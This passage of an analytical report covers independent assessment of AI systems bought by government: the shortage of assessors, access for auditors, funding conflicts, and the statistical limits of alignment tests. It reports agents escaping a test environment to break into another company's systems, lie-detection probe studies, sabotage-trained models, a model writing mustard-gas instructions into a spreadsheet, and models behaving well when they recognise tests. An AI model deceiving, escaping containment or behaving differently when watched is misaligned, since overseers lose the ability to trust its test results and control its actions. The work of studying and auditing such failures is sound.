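For the document assistant, professionalization would show the agency that the person who designed the test was qualified. Process certification would show that the firm's procedure for sampling and marking forms met a standard, and accreditation would show that the firm was competent and impartial in that type of work. None of these would certify the assistant itself, a step the government left out of its plan.

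The UK government chose to start with professionalization because it thought the market too immature for the other two models. Certifying a method requires some agreement on what a good method is, and assurance firms often combine several methods to suit each customer. The government also pointed to the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme for technology products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. Accreditation had started on a small scale, with UKAS running a pilot for organizations that certify a company's AI management system, meaning its policies and procedures for managing AI, against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

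This order makes sense, because it takes competent people to agree on a competent method. But certifying people is similarly difficult, because an exam has to test an accepted body of practice. The government recognized this and judged that it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body immediately. It planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills assessors need. A certification or registration scheme would follow, probably starting with auditors, whose work is relatively mature.

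A consortium began this work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. It has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS, the professional institute for information technology, leads it. UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Chartered Quality Institute are also members. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

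- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering those who follow it
- a statement of the information that assessors need from their customers
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with other countries' schemes
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including the choice between certification and registration

In the middle of that year, this work was still under way. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, which the British technology trade association announced in December 2026, describes the consortium as driving work on the profession and calls for investment in the technical literacy of regulators, buyers and practitioners. Some of the consortium's members could eventually earn money from certification. This isn't unusual, but many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed also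 thought their own organization was best placed to run a certification scheme.

Even if the British plan stays on schedule, it will not immediately increase the number of assessors. A skills framework sets out what colleges should teach, but students then need time to learn it and gain experience. US agencies that need assessors in 2027 will get little benefit from the plan, though they could borrow the framework once it exists.

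### Officials who can commission and read an assessment

GAO's cases show how a lack of expertise affects a purchase before anyone thinks of hiring an outside assessor. At VA, officials on the Automated Decision Support effort, which is meant to speed up benefits for veterans and their families, struggled to set good evaluation factors, the criteria an agency uses to compare bids. They told GAO that they had too little technical expertise and needed the right experts during the award phase to pick the vendors most able to help.

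A poor choice of criteria is hard to fix later. If the solicitation for a document assistant doesn't mention accuracy on the agency's own forms, bidders have no reason to provide evidence of it, and the agency may end up comparing prices and polished demonstrations. An official would need to know quite a lot about AI to notice the omission.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, relies on experts to oversee the vendor of a system that flags unusual network activity. CISA officials told GAO that, after the contract award, they had difficulty getting access to data scientists and cybersecurity experts, which delayed their work on the acquisition. If a cybersecurity agency has this difficulty, a benefits office probably does too.

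Agencies also need legal expertise. Officials on the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Maven program held a two-day summit with legal, program and contracting staff about data rights and intellectual property. Afterwards, they told GAO that they still needed more training on the relevant clauses in AI contracts.

OMB tells agencies to assemble mixed teams for AI purchases. These teams help an agency whose data scientists and buyers work in different departments, but not one that has no data scientists. An agency with only two data scientists will have to choose which purchases they work on.

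An agency can also pay for expertise. The Army's Project Linchpin, for instance, has a contract for test and evaluation services. Experts then do some of the work, but an official still has to specify the tests and judge whether the contractor ran them well.

Sharing experience would be a cheaper way for agencies to get more use from scarce experts. If VA learns which evaluation factors predict a good system, other benefits offices could use them without hiring the same experts. But GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, VA and GSA weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies didn't require it. OMB wanted agencies to share such knowledge in an online repository built by GSA, but officials at all four agencies said they weren't prepared to. GAO recommended that each agency change its policy, and all four agreed. GSA also holds monthly meetings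 for federal staff who work with AI. Collecting lessons and holding meetings don't replace experts, but together they might reduce the work experts repeat across agencies.

### The US government's testing center

An agency without its own experts might hope for help from the government's AI testing center, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The administration recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center is supposed to work with other agencies to evaluate the security of AI systems and develop methods that others can use.

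The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Ten of the AAL-2 audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would use up that budget and leave nothing for developing methods or helping agencies with their purchases.

The center has also had trouble keeping leaders. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent leader, and AP reported that other staff had left.

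The center may soon lose its most experienced people. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in October that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser and the national cyber director. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency. Critics told AP that the White House might influence the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Losing three senior people would still be a lot for an office that AP calls "tiny".

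The center has stopped publishing its research, which may matter more to an agency buying AI. Officials could learn from published evaluations how to specify a test and what a useful result looks like. Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped.

Congress could give the center a firmer basis. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A committee vote is an early step, though, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

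A larger budget wouldn't necessarily help with ordinary government purchases either. The UK government says its AI Security Institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and leaves most other assurance to someone else. Even with eight times the money, a center with that focus would be unlikely to test how well a document assistant reads pay slips.

### New laws increase the demand

Lawmakers are starting to require assessments that these same people would have to carry out. Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028, which would take more work than a single check before release. California lawmakers also considered outside assessment in 2026, in SB 813 and AB 1405. By September, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described "a growing chorus" of policymakers, companies and advocates asking for independent assessments.

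European rules may create less demand for outside assessors than they appear to. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that help decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 43 lets providers of most of the listed high-risk uses, including benefits, assess their own systems. Approval from a notified body, an assessment organization designated by a national authority, is required mainly for some biometric systems and for products such as medical devices. The EU has also delayed its requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

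The delay gives the field more time to train people, but it may also give firms less reason to do so. A firm that spends two years training an assessor needs to expect customers afterward, and lawmakers who have postponed a rule once can do it again. Groves and colleagues concluded that regulation and market demand would be the main forces behind a profession. In 2025, when governments were moving toward deregulation, they expected that companies might no longer have compliance as a reason to buy assurance. The 2026 proposals move toward more regulation, which is good for demand but doesn't make it very predictable.

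Private customers compete with government for assessors. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors want assurance evidence before they commit money and that insurers consider it when deciding on coverage. Some techUK members sell assurance, so techUK may be inclined to see strong demand. If it is right, government agencies will have to outbid banks and hospitals for people who can test AI systems.

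Public funding could make it less risky to invest in training. The European think tank interface has urged the EU and its member states to use grants and competitions to support a market for assessing general-purpose models, so that capacity keeps up with demand. This could ease the shortage of outside assessors, but agencies would still need officials who can use their reports.

### Whether automation can stretch the supply

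If software did more of the testing, the same number of assessors could handle more systems, but how many more depends on which parts of the work it replaces. An assessor of the document assistant might spend ten days deciding what to test and designing the tests, three days running them and five days interpreting the results. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible for a new system. Software that ran all the tests would cut the job from 18 days to 15, so the assessor could do six assessments in the time that five used to take.

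Automation helps more when the vendor replaces the model and the agency reruns the old tests. Because the design work is already done, automation cuts the job from eight days to five. That saving is worthwhile, particularly for systems that change every few months.

AI might eventually design the tests and interpret the results too, which would greatly change how many trained assessors are needed. So far there is little sign of this in the most demanding work, as METR found when it had models design evaluations. Assessments of simpler systems may be easier to automate, but someone has to verify that the automated assessor works, which is especially difficult for tests of alignment.

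Buyers also can't assume that tools already on the market work. The UK government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, some of which may work better. For now, a tool is most useful to an expert who knows when not to trust it. An official who lacks that knowledge could be worse off with a compliance dashboard than without one, because they might trust it when it wrongly shows no problems.

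### Whether early credentials would certify weak methods

Credentials could attract people to the field and help agencies find them. Nearly everyone Groves and colleagues interviewed thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. But a credential can also give official approval to methods that don't work well, and it may be hard to withdraw once thousands of people have paid for it.

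New York City's Local Law 144 illustrates this with a required method rather than a credential. It requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools using the impact ratio, which compares the rate at which a tool selects members of one group with the rate for the group it selects most often. Given enough applicants, a tool that selected them at random would have an almost perfect ratio. An auditor could follow the required method exactly and still not notice that the tool was useless for hiring, because the ratio doesn't measure accuracy.

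Another weakness of standards for management systems is that they may check whether a company has a process but not how good it is. Interviewees complained that ISO/IEC 42001 often does this. One auditor said that a company could meet some of the criteria with either a tiny effort or an enormous one. The benefits agency may learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that its vendor has a procedure for reviewing errors, but not whether anybody follows it carefully.

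Credentials can also fail to attract experienced assessors. Groves and colleagues note that established assessors already get work through their reputation and may not bother with an exam. If mostly beginners take it, the certificate could become a sign of inexperience. Certificates can also become outdated, since an assessor who qualified by testing chatbots may know little about AI agents a few years later.

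Supporters reply that an imperfect standard at least gets companies used to outside scrutiny, and that a profession can improve its methods over time, as medicine and accounting did. This is reasonable for skills that are already well understood, such as drawing a representative sample or checking a company's records against its claims, because an exam can test them fairly and they won't be obsolete next year. It is much less convincing for skills such as judging whether an AI agent would deceive its user, where experts don't agree on what a good test is.

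Certifying these skills separately is the sensible compromise. Groves and colleagues recommend modular tracks, so that a certificate shows what its holder can do and new specialties can be added. The UK's plan to begin with auditing is broadly consistent with this. Certificates in fast-moving specialties should also expire. Renewing them would take assessors time and money, but it would prevent the worst cases of outdated knowledge.

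Until better credentials exist, an agency can ask assessors to demonstrate their skills. The benefits agency could give each bidding firm 100 old forms with the assistant's answers, including a few serious errors, and ask the firm to find the errors and explain what it would test next. The agency would probably learn more from this than from a certificate, but only if it has an official who can recognize a good answer.

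## What assessors may examine and who pays them

Even skilled assessors can test only what the vendor gives them access to. If the vendor of the document assistant only lets an assessor submit forms and read the answers, the assessor can count the mistakes but can't find out why the assistant sometimes makes up an income figure, or whether the vendor saw the problem in its own tests and sold the product anyway. The vendor usually decides how much more the assessor sees, and often pays the assessor's fee.

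### Grades of access

The table lists the main kinds of access. In it, "activations" are the numbers a trained network computes while it handles a particular input.

| What the assessor gets | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries: submit inputs and read the answers | The assistant gets 98 percent of forms right; it makes no more mistakes for one group of applicants than for another | Why it makes mistakes; anything the test forms don't trigger |
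| Reasoning records: the text a model writes while working toward an answer | The assistant noticed that a pay slip was missing and guessed anyway | Reasons the model didn't write down |
| Fine-tuning: train a copy of the model further | The model probably lacks a dangerous ability and isn't just declining to show it | How the unmodified model behaves in ordinary use |
| Activations and weights | The product contains the model the vendor named; its internal state shows signs of deception | The meaning of many internal patterns, which researchers can't yet interpret |
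| Internal documents, logs and interviews | The vendor ran the tests it describes and followed its own release rules | Anything staff never recorded or the vendor withholds |

A vendor can grant some kinds of access without granting others. For the benefits agency, the vendor's log of past errors might be more useful than the model's weights, which federal guidance advises agencies not to demand. Independent auditors typically get access only to the public interface, according to the article *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*.

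Assessors who can only query a model can miss a lot. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite an exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, while the team limited to queries did not. This was a single exercise, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

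### How much extra access helps

Goyal and colleagues tried to measure what each extra grade of access is worth. They treat access as one of three resources an auditor needs, along with data (how many queries the auditor can make) and computing power. Their simulated auditor is a "probe", a small neural network that takes in whatever an auditor could see and gives a verdict. The method works as follows:

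1. Choose something to find out, such as whether a model is lying, and a way to score the verdicts.
2. Choose several amounts of access, data and computing power.
3. For each combination, train a probe with only those resources and score it on examples it hasn't seen.
4. Find the combinations that score equally well. If one has little access and a lot of data, and another has the reverse, an auditor can trade access for data.

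Their lie-detection task used four open-weight language models. In each transcript, a user asks a model whether a statement is true, and the model has separate instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the instructions. With more access, it also received the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, and then the activations in one layer after another, starting with the layer nearest the output.

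The score is the chance that the probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 transcripts but no activations, the probes averaged 0.90. With activations from one layer, they reached 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by running the transcripts itself and handing over the activations from one layer, without releasing the weights.

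The probes were much worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on to 0.67 on other kinds. On one kind, in which a model under pressure picks a different answer from its usual one, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data usually made this slightly worse. An assessor won't know in advance what sort of lie to look for, so the 0.98 is weak evidence of how well such a detector would work on the document assistant.

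The other two tasks used small classifiers (models that sort cases into two groups). To estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people, the auditor mostly needed data. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The last task was to detect whether a developer had swapped the model's real response for its response to another input. A probe that saw only the final predictions could do no better than guess, no matter how much data it had. Giving it the raw scores and the internal layers as well raised its average to roughly 0.7, which is still far from reliable.

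These results come from simulations of classifiers with only five inputs each, and a better-designed probe might need fewer resources. But they suggest that an agency should decide what it wants to know before it argues about access. The benefits agency should ask to run more forms if it wants to check the 98 percent claim, but that won't help much if it suspects that the vendor is tampering with the answers.

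### What an audit of a job service could and couldn't see

Assessors can learn a lot from an agency's own records even if the software stays closed. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) describes an audit by her firm, Eticas, of the job service run by Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. The service's analysts use a commercial platform, TalentClue, to search for candidates and draw up shortlists for employers.

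The auditors received about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The records listed the candidate's sex, age, country of origin and education; the job's sector, salary band and contract type; and how far the candidate got.

Overall, women made up 51.5 percent of the service's registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But for jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43 percent of women and 9.45 percent of men. The ratio of those rates is 0.786, just below the 0.80 that US practitioners use as a benchmark for adverse impact. For full-time jobs, the ratio was 0.758. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labor force. The service may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data.

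The auditors couldn't determine what caused these differences. Neither they nor Barcelona Activa could see TalentClue's matching rules or any fairness tests it had run. The auditors didn't know whether the platform matched exact keywords or used a more sophisticated method. The records also left out candidates' qualifications and experience, so men and women may have differed in ways the auditors couldn't see.

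The vendor was responsible for only part of this. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the search terms its analysts used or their reasons for rejecting candidates, though it could have recorded both without TalentClue's permission. With those records, auditors could have repeated the searches with small changes to the profiles and begun to separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. An agency that wants an audit later should start keeping such records when it deploys the system.

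The funding also limited the audit's scope. An EU research project paid for the work on the condition that it cover only bias and fairness, so the auditors flagged possible privacy and governance risks but didn't assess them. Even a funder with no ties to the vendor can narrow an audit.

### Testing agents safely

Access is harder to grant when the test could hurt someone. In 2026, AI agents attacked real business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). After incidents in its own tests, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models on July 23, as it described in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed the evaluations.

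A halt like this can be reasonable, but an agency waiting for an outside evaluation would have had to delay its purchase or go ahead without one. A company could also withdraw access because it expected bad results, and outsiders would have trouble distinguishing that from a reasonable halt.

An assessor needs little more than the forms and a computer to test whether the document assistant reads forms correctly. Testing whether an agent can break into a network requires giving it tools and something to attack. To do this safely, the assessor needs a separate network with realistic copies of the targets and no working passwords for real systems, and a person who watches the agent and can stop it. Someone also has to check the containment for gaps, since a capable agent may find one that its testers missed.

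All this takes engineers and equipment and slows each test. The expense is hardest on small nonprofits, which do much of this work. Assessors could reduce the cost by sharing a secure facility, but whoever ran it would then have power over who gets to test.

### When the assessed company chooses and pays

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that this can create a conflict of interest. The conflict can affect the results even if every assessor is honest.

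Suppose the document assistant gets 2.5 percent of forms wrong, so it misses the 98 percent accuracy target. An assessor who tests 500 forms still has about a 29 percent chance of finding errors in ten or fewer and reporting a pass. If the vendor hires three assessors and shows the agency only the best report, the chance of a pass rises to about 65 percent. An agency can reduce this problem by requiring vendors to disclose every assessment they commissioned.

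Assessors also have a motive to please the customers who pay them. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares AI auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked a rating could go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this, because strict agencies lost business immediately, while lax ones faced penalties only years later, if at all. Scholl argues that a market of licensed AI auditors would have the same problem. The comparison fits a commercial auditing industry quite well, but it is a little unfair to the nonprofits that do much of the frontier work now, because they have less to gain from extra business.

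A company can also keep an unwelcome finding from the public. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. According to two people familiar with the talks, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on October 5, 2026, weeks after both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek approval over the full text.

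Assessors depend on the company's employees too. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the remaining employees may be more careful about what they tell assessors.

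### Pooled funding and neutral assignment

In a pooled fund, developers contribute money that someone else spends. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* outlines a version run by an independent nonprofit with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum requirements for assessors, such as experience in red teaming and good internal security, and list approved methods. Assessors would then no longer depend on fees from the companies they assess. But companies that contribute voluntarily can stop, and assessors paid by the fund still need a developer's permission to access its systems.

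The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit and oversee auditing firms, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Assigning auditors would address the problem Scholl describes, because a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a lenient one, and the auditor wouldn't lose its next job for finding fault.

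The scheme's weak point is that developers join voluntarily, so one that dislikes its auditor could leave. Governments could discourage this by giving preference to products with a clearinghouse audit, although this would work only if enough agencies did it.

Neutral bodies can also become less strict over time. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In August 2026 it reported such large improvements at the four biggest firms that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questions what caused them. The improvements may be real, but few outsiders can check. The Federation of American Scientists also expects partisan influence over federal agencies to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions, which is a problem for a proposal that relies on federal oversight.

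Government testers avoid the payment problem but still face the access problem. The US testing center works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). The EU has made a little more progress on access. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose systemic risks need to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

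### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and can see material that the company wouldn't send out. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture.

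An investigation at OpenAI that summer had shown how little a short visit achieves. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, though they said the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

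On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organizations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.
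- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyze the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will see raw reasoning records, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of its access requests and OpenAI's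 answers.

This is much better than queries alone, but it falls well short of the "employee-level" access Altman had promised, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and others noted. Transluce itself says the access isn't comparable. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that none will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI.

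The Transluce terms also show that removing the fee doesn't make an assessor fully independent. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Embedding gives assessors the most to examine, but it does the least to stop the company from choosing them. A clearinghouse that assigned embedded assessors could in principle combine this access with independent selection, but only if developers agreed to admit people they hadn't picked.

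### Why developers limit access

Developers have some good reasons to be careful about giving assessors access. Goyal and colleagues note that even ordinary query access can let people extract training data, copy a model's abilities into a rival product or find ways around its safeguards. Stolen weights would be worse, because the thief could run the model with no safeguards. Providing access also takes staff time and computing power.

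If assessors work on the developer's premises, the weights never leave the building, which addresses much of the security concern. For some claims, such as differences in error rates between groups, the developer can let assessors run more queries instead of examining the model's internals. The cost is small for the largest companies but could be a serious burden for a small vendor like the one that sells the document assistant, so the agency may have to pay for the vendor's time.

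Trade secrets are harder to deal with because the information a company most wants to protect may be what an assessor needs to judge the risk. Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants’ audits* suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold when publication could enable harm. The assessor's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and any serious disagreement would still go on record. This approach seems right for security risks and could also work for commercial secrets.

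Developers also worry that embedded evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but experienced assessors are so scarce that some developers might have to wait for one or accept someone less experienced. Another measure would have the laboratory's employees watch the evaluators work, which could make other employees reluctant to speak to the evaluators.

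## What tests of alignment can and cannot show

An assessor with every kind of access still needs a test that measures the right thing. The benefits agency can test accuracy by running 2,000 old forms through the document assistant and counting the mistakes. It is much harder to test whether the assistant would invent an income figure or open case files it has no reason to read, because such tendencies may appear rarely, or only when nobody seems to be checking.

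Alignment tests are good at finding common faults but poor at showing that a system has no rare or hidden ones, which is usually what a buyer wants to know.

### One test from scenario to score

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an unusually large alignment test, in which one AI model examines another:

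1. Researchers write about 770 short descriptions of situations in which a model might behave badly.
2. An auditor model, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 without the usual refusals, takes one description and builds the situation. It writes the standing instructions, plays the user, and makes up tools and their output. If an approach leads nowhere, it can rewind the conversation and try another.
3. A filter looks for needlessly unrealistic details in the simulated users and tools.
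4. A grading model reads the whole transcript and scores it on more than twenty qualities, such as whether the tested model deceived the user or ignored explicit limits.
5. Anthropic repeats each description three times and averages the scores over roughly 2,400 investigations.

Suppose one description was about a missing pay slip. The auditor model might write a benefits agency's instructions, supply an application with no proof of income, and play a caseworker who wants the finished form by noon. If the tested model made up an income figure, the grading model would probably give it a bad score for misleading the user. Averaging that score with those from the other investigations would then hide it.

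An average score can hide how dangerous a model's worst behavior is. In Anthropic's example, a model that gives detailed help with chemical weapons a quarter of the time and one that always helps to sabotage a friend's birthday party could get similar middling scores for cooperating with misuse. An official who sees only the average can't tell which of the two the agency is buying, and would have to look at the spread of scores or read the worst transcripts.

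A model also assigns the grades. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, thezvi complains that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude. If the auditor, the grader and the tested model share a blind spot, the test won't reveal it. Anthropic partly addresses this with a smaller public version of the test, in which models from three developers grade each transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at or near the top on safety in that version too.

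Anthropic has also tested the method on models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. The automated audit identified them, but only with the help of a human reviewer, because some of the dangerous models had scores much like those of models that were merely erratic.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agency removes the pay slips from 1,000 old applications, runs them through the assistant, and finds no invented figures. The assistant might still invent figures occasionally. If it does so at a rate r, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ.

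The usual upper limit on a failure rate r is the rate at which n trials would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no failures, so that (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so the 95 percent upper bound on r is about 3/n. With 1,000 clean trials, that is 0.3 percent. If the agency then processes a million applications with missing pay slips, the test result is still compatible with about 3,000 invented figures.

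An evaluator would need 300,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a system fails no more than once in 100,000. That is feasible if software can mark the answers. If a person has to spend five minutes reading each transcript, the reading would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work.

This is the favorable case, because real trials aren't independent. Anthropic's test involved around 100,000 queries to the model. If every query counted as a separate trial and some behavior never appeared, the upper bound on its rate would be 0.003 percent. But the queries cluster around 770 descriptions. If all the queries about one description tend to come out the same way, there are effectively about 770 trials, and the bound is 0.4 percent, about 130 times higher. The true bound is somewhere between the two. Anthropic warns that the test is vastly smaller than a full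 deployment and is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures.

The trials also don't represent real use. Researchers pick situations where they expect trouble, which may make a model look worse than it would in an ordinary office. They can also miss situations where a model misbehaves. In a small pilot, Anthropic's auditor model gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated desktop with a word processor and a spreadsheet. In one case, Opus 4.6 put detailed instructions for producing mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Such misuse was absent or much rarer in the text-only tests, and the previous model did similarly on the desktop. Good results in a chat window would therefore give limited assurance to an agency that lets a model operate its case-management screens.

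Failures in real use also come in clusters. If the assistant misreads one large employer's pay slips, the agency will see an error on nearly every application from that employer, perhaps in the same week, rather than a few errors scattered over the year.

Replaying real work gives a better sample. Anthropic reran 9,000 random requests that its staff had made to its programming assistant, this time using Claude Opus 4.6, and found no sabotage. If the requests are treated as independent trials, the upper bound on the rate of sabotage is about one in 3,000. That bound applies only to Anthropic's programming work and to sabotage that the checkers could recognize. The benefits agency could run the same test on its old applications, and the result would be more relevant to its purchase than any published score.

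### When the model recognizes the test

All these calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, undermines that assumption.

In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes a share a of the tests, it can fail only in the remaining share, 1 − a, so an assessor measures a true failure rate of r as (1 − a)r. If the true failure rate is 1 percent and the model recognizes 90 percent of tests, the assessor measures 0.1 percent. An agency with a limit of 0.5 percent would accept the model, although its true failure rate is twice the limit.

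A test record with no failures becomes weaker evidence in the same proportion. Only (1 − a)n of the trials are informative, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n).

| Clean trials | Failures per million uses that remain possible if the model recognizes no tests | The same if it recognizes 90 percent of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
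| 100,000 | 30 | 300 |

More trials can make up for a model that recognizes most tests, but not for one that recognizes all of them.

Nobody knows how often models recognize that they are being tested, and the rate can change a great deal while a single model is still in training. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over an experimental training run.

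How often a model mentions being tested is a poor guide to whether it can recognize a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent three working days testing an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for attempts to sabotage safety research, and Anthropic published the findings in the system card. AISI found no sabotage. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3 percent of interactions, compared with about 11 percent for two earlier Claude models. But when AISI asked it to judge single interactions, it recognized an evaluation 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 15 and 12.5 percent for the earlier models. When shown one real and one simulated conversation, it identified the simulation 80 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

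The drop in mentions was misleading, because the tests had become less convincing. The measured failure rate also depends on the value of a. In the worst case, a true failure rate of 1 percent would appear as 0.98 percent if a were 2.3 percent, but as 0.55 percent if a were 45.5 percent. Even 45.5 percent isn't quite the right value for the formula, because a model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise be thinking about whether it is being tested.

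Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before its release but withheld a formal assessment because of evaluation awareness. Apollo received early versions of the model on January 24 and 26. Preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would have taken a long time to develop. In a statement agreed with Anthropic, Apollo wrote that its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment" of the model.

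Apollo tested the model and found nothing egregious. Apollo itself says this does not amount to assurance, though an official could easily mistake it for that. The model's outputs also mentioned being tested far more often in Apollo's tests than in AISI's, which suggests that the rate of such mentions depends on the test as much as on the model. An agency therefore can't assume that a rate measured in one test will hold in others.

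Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is, since a model that treats an implausible scenario as fiction may do things it wouldn't do in earnest. Assessors can't count on a model's written reasoning to explain why it acted as it did, because such reasoning has become less reliable.

### When the model cheats

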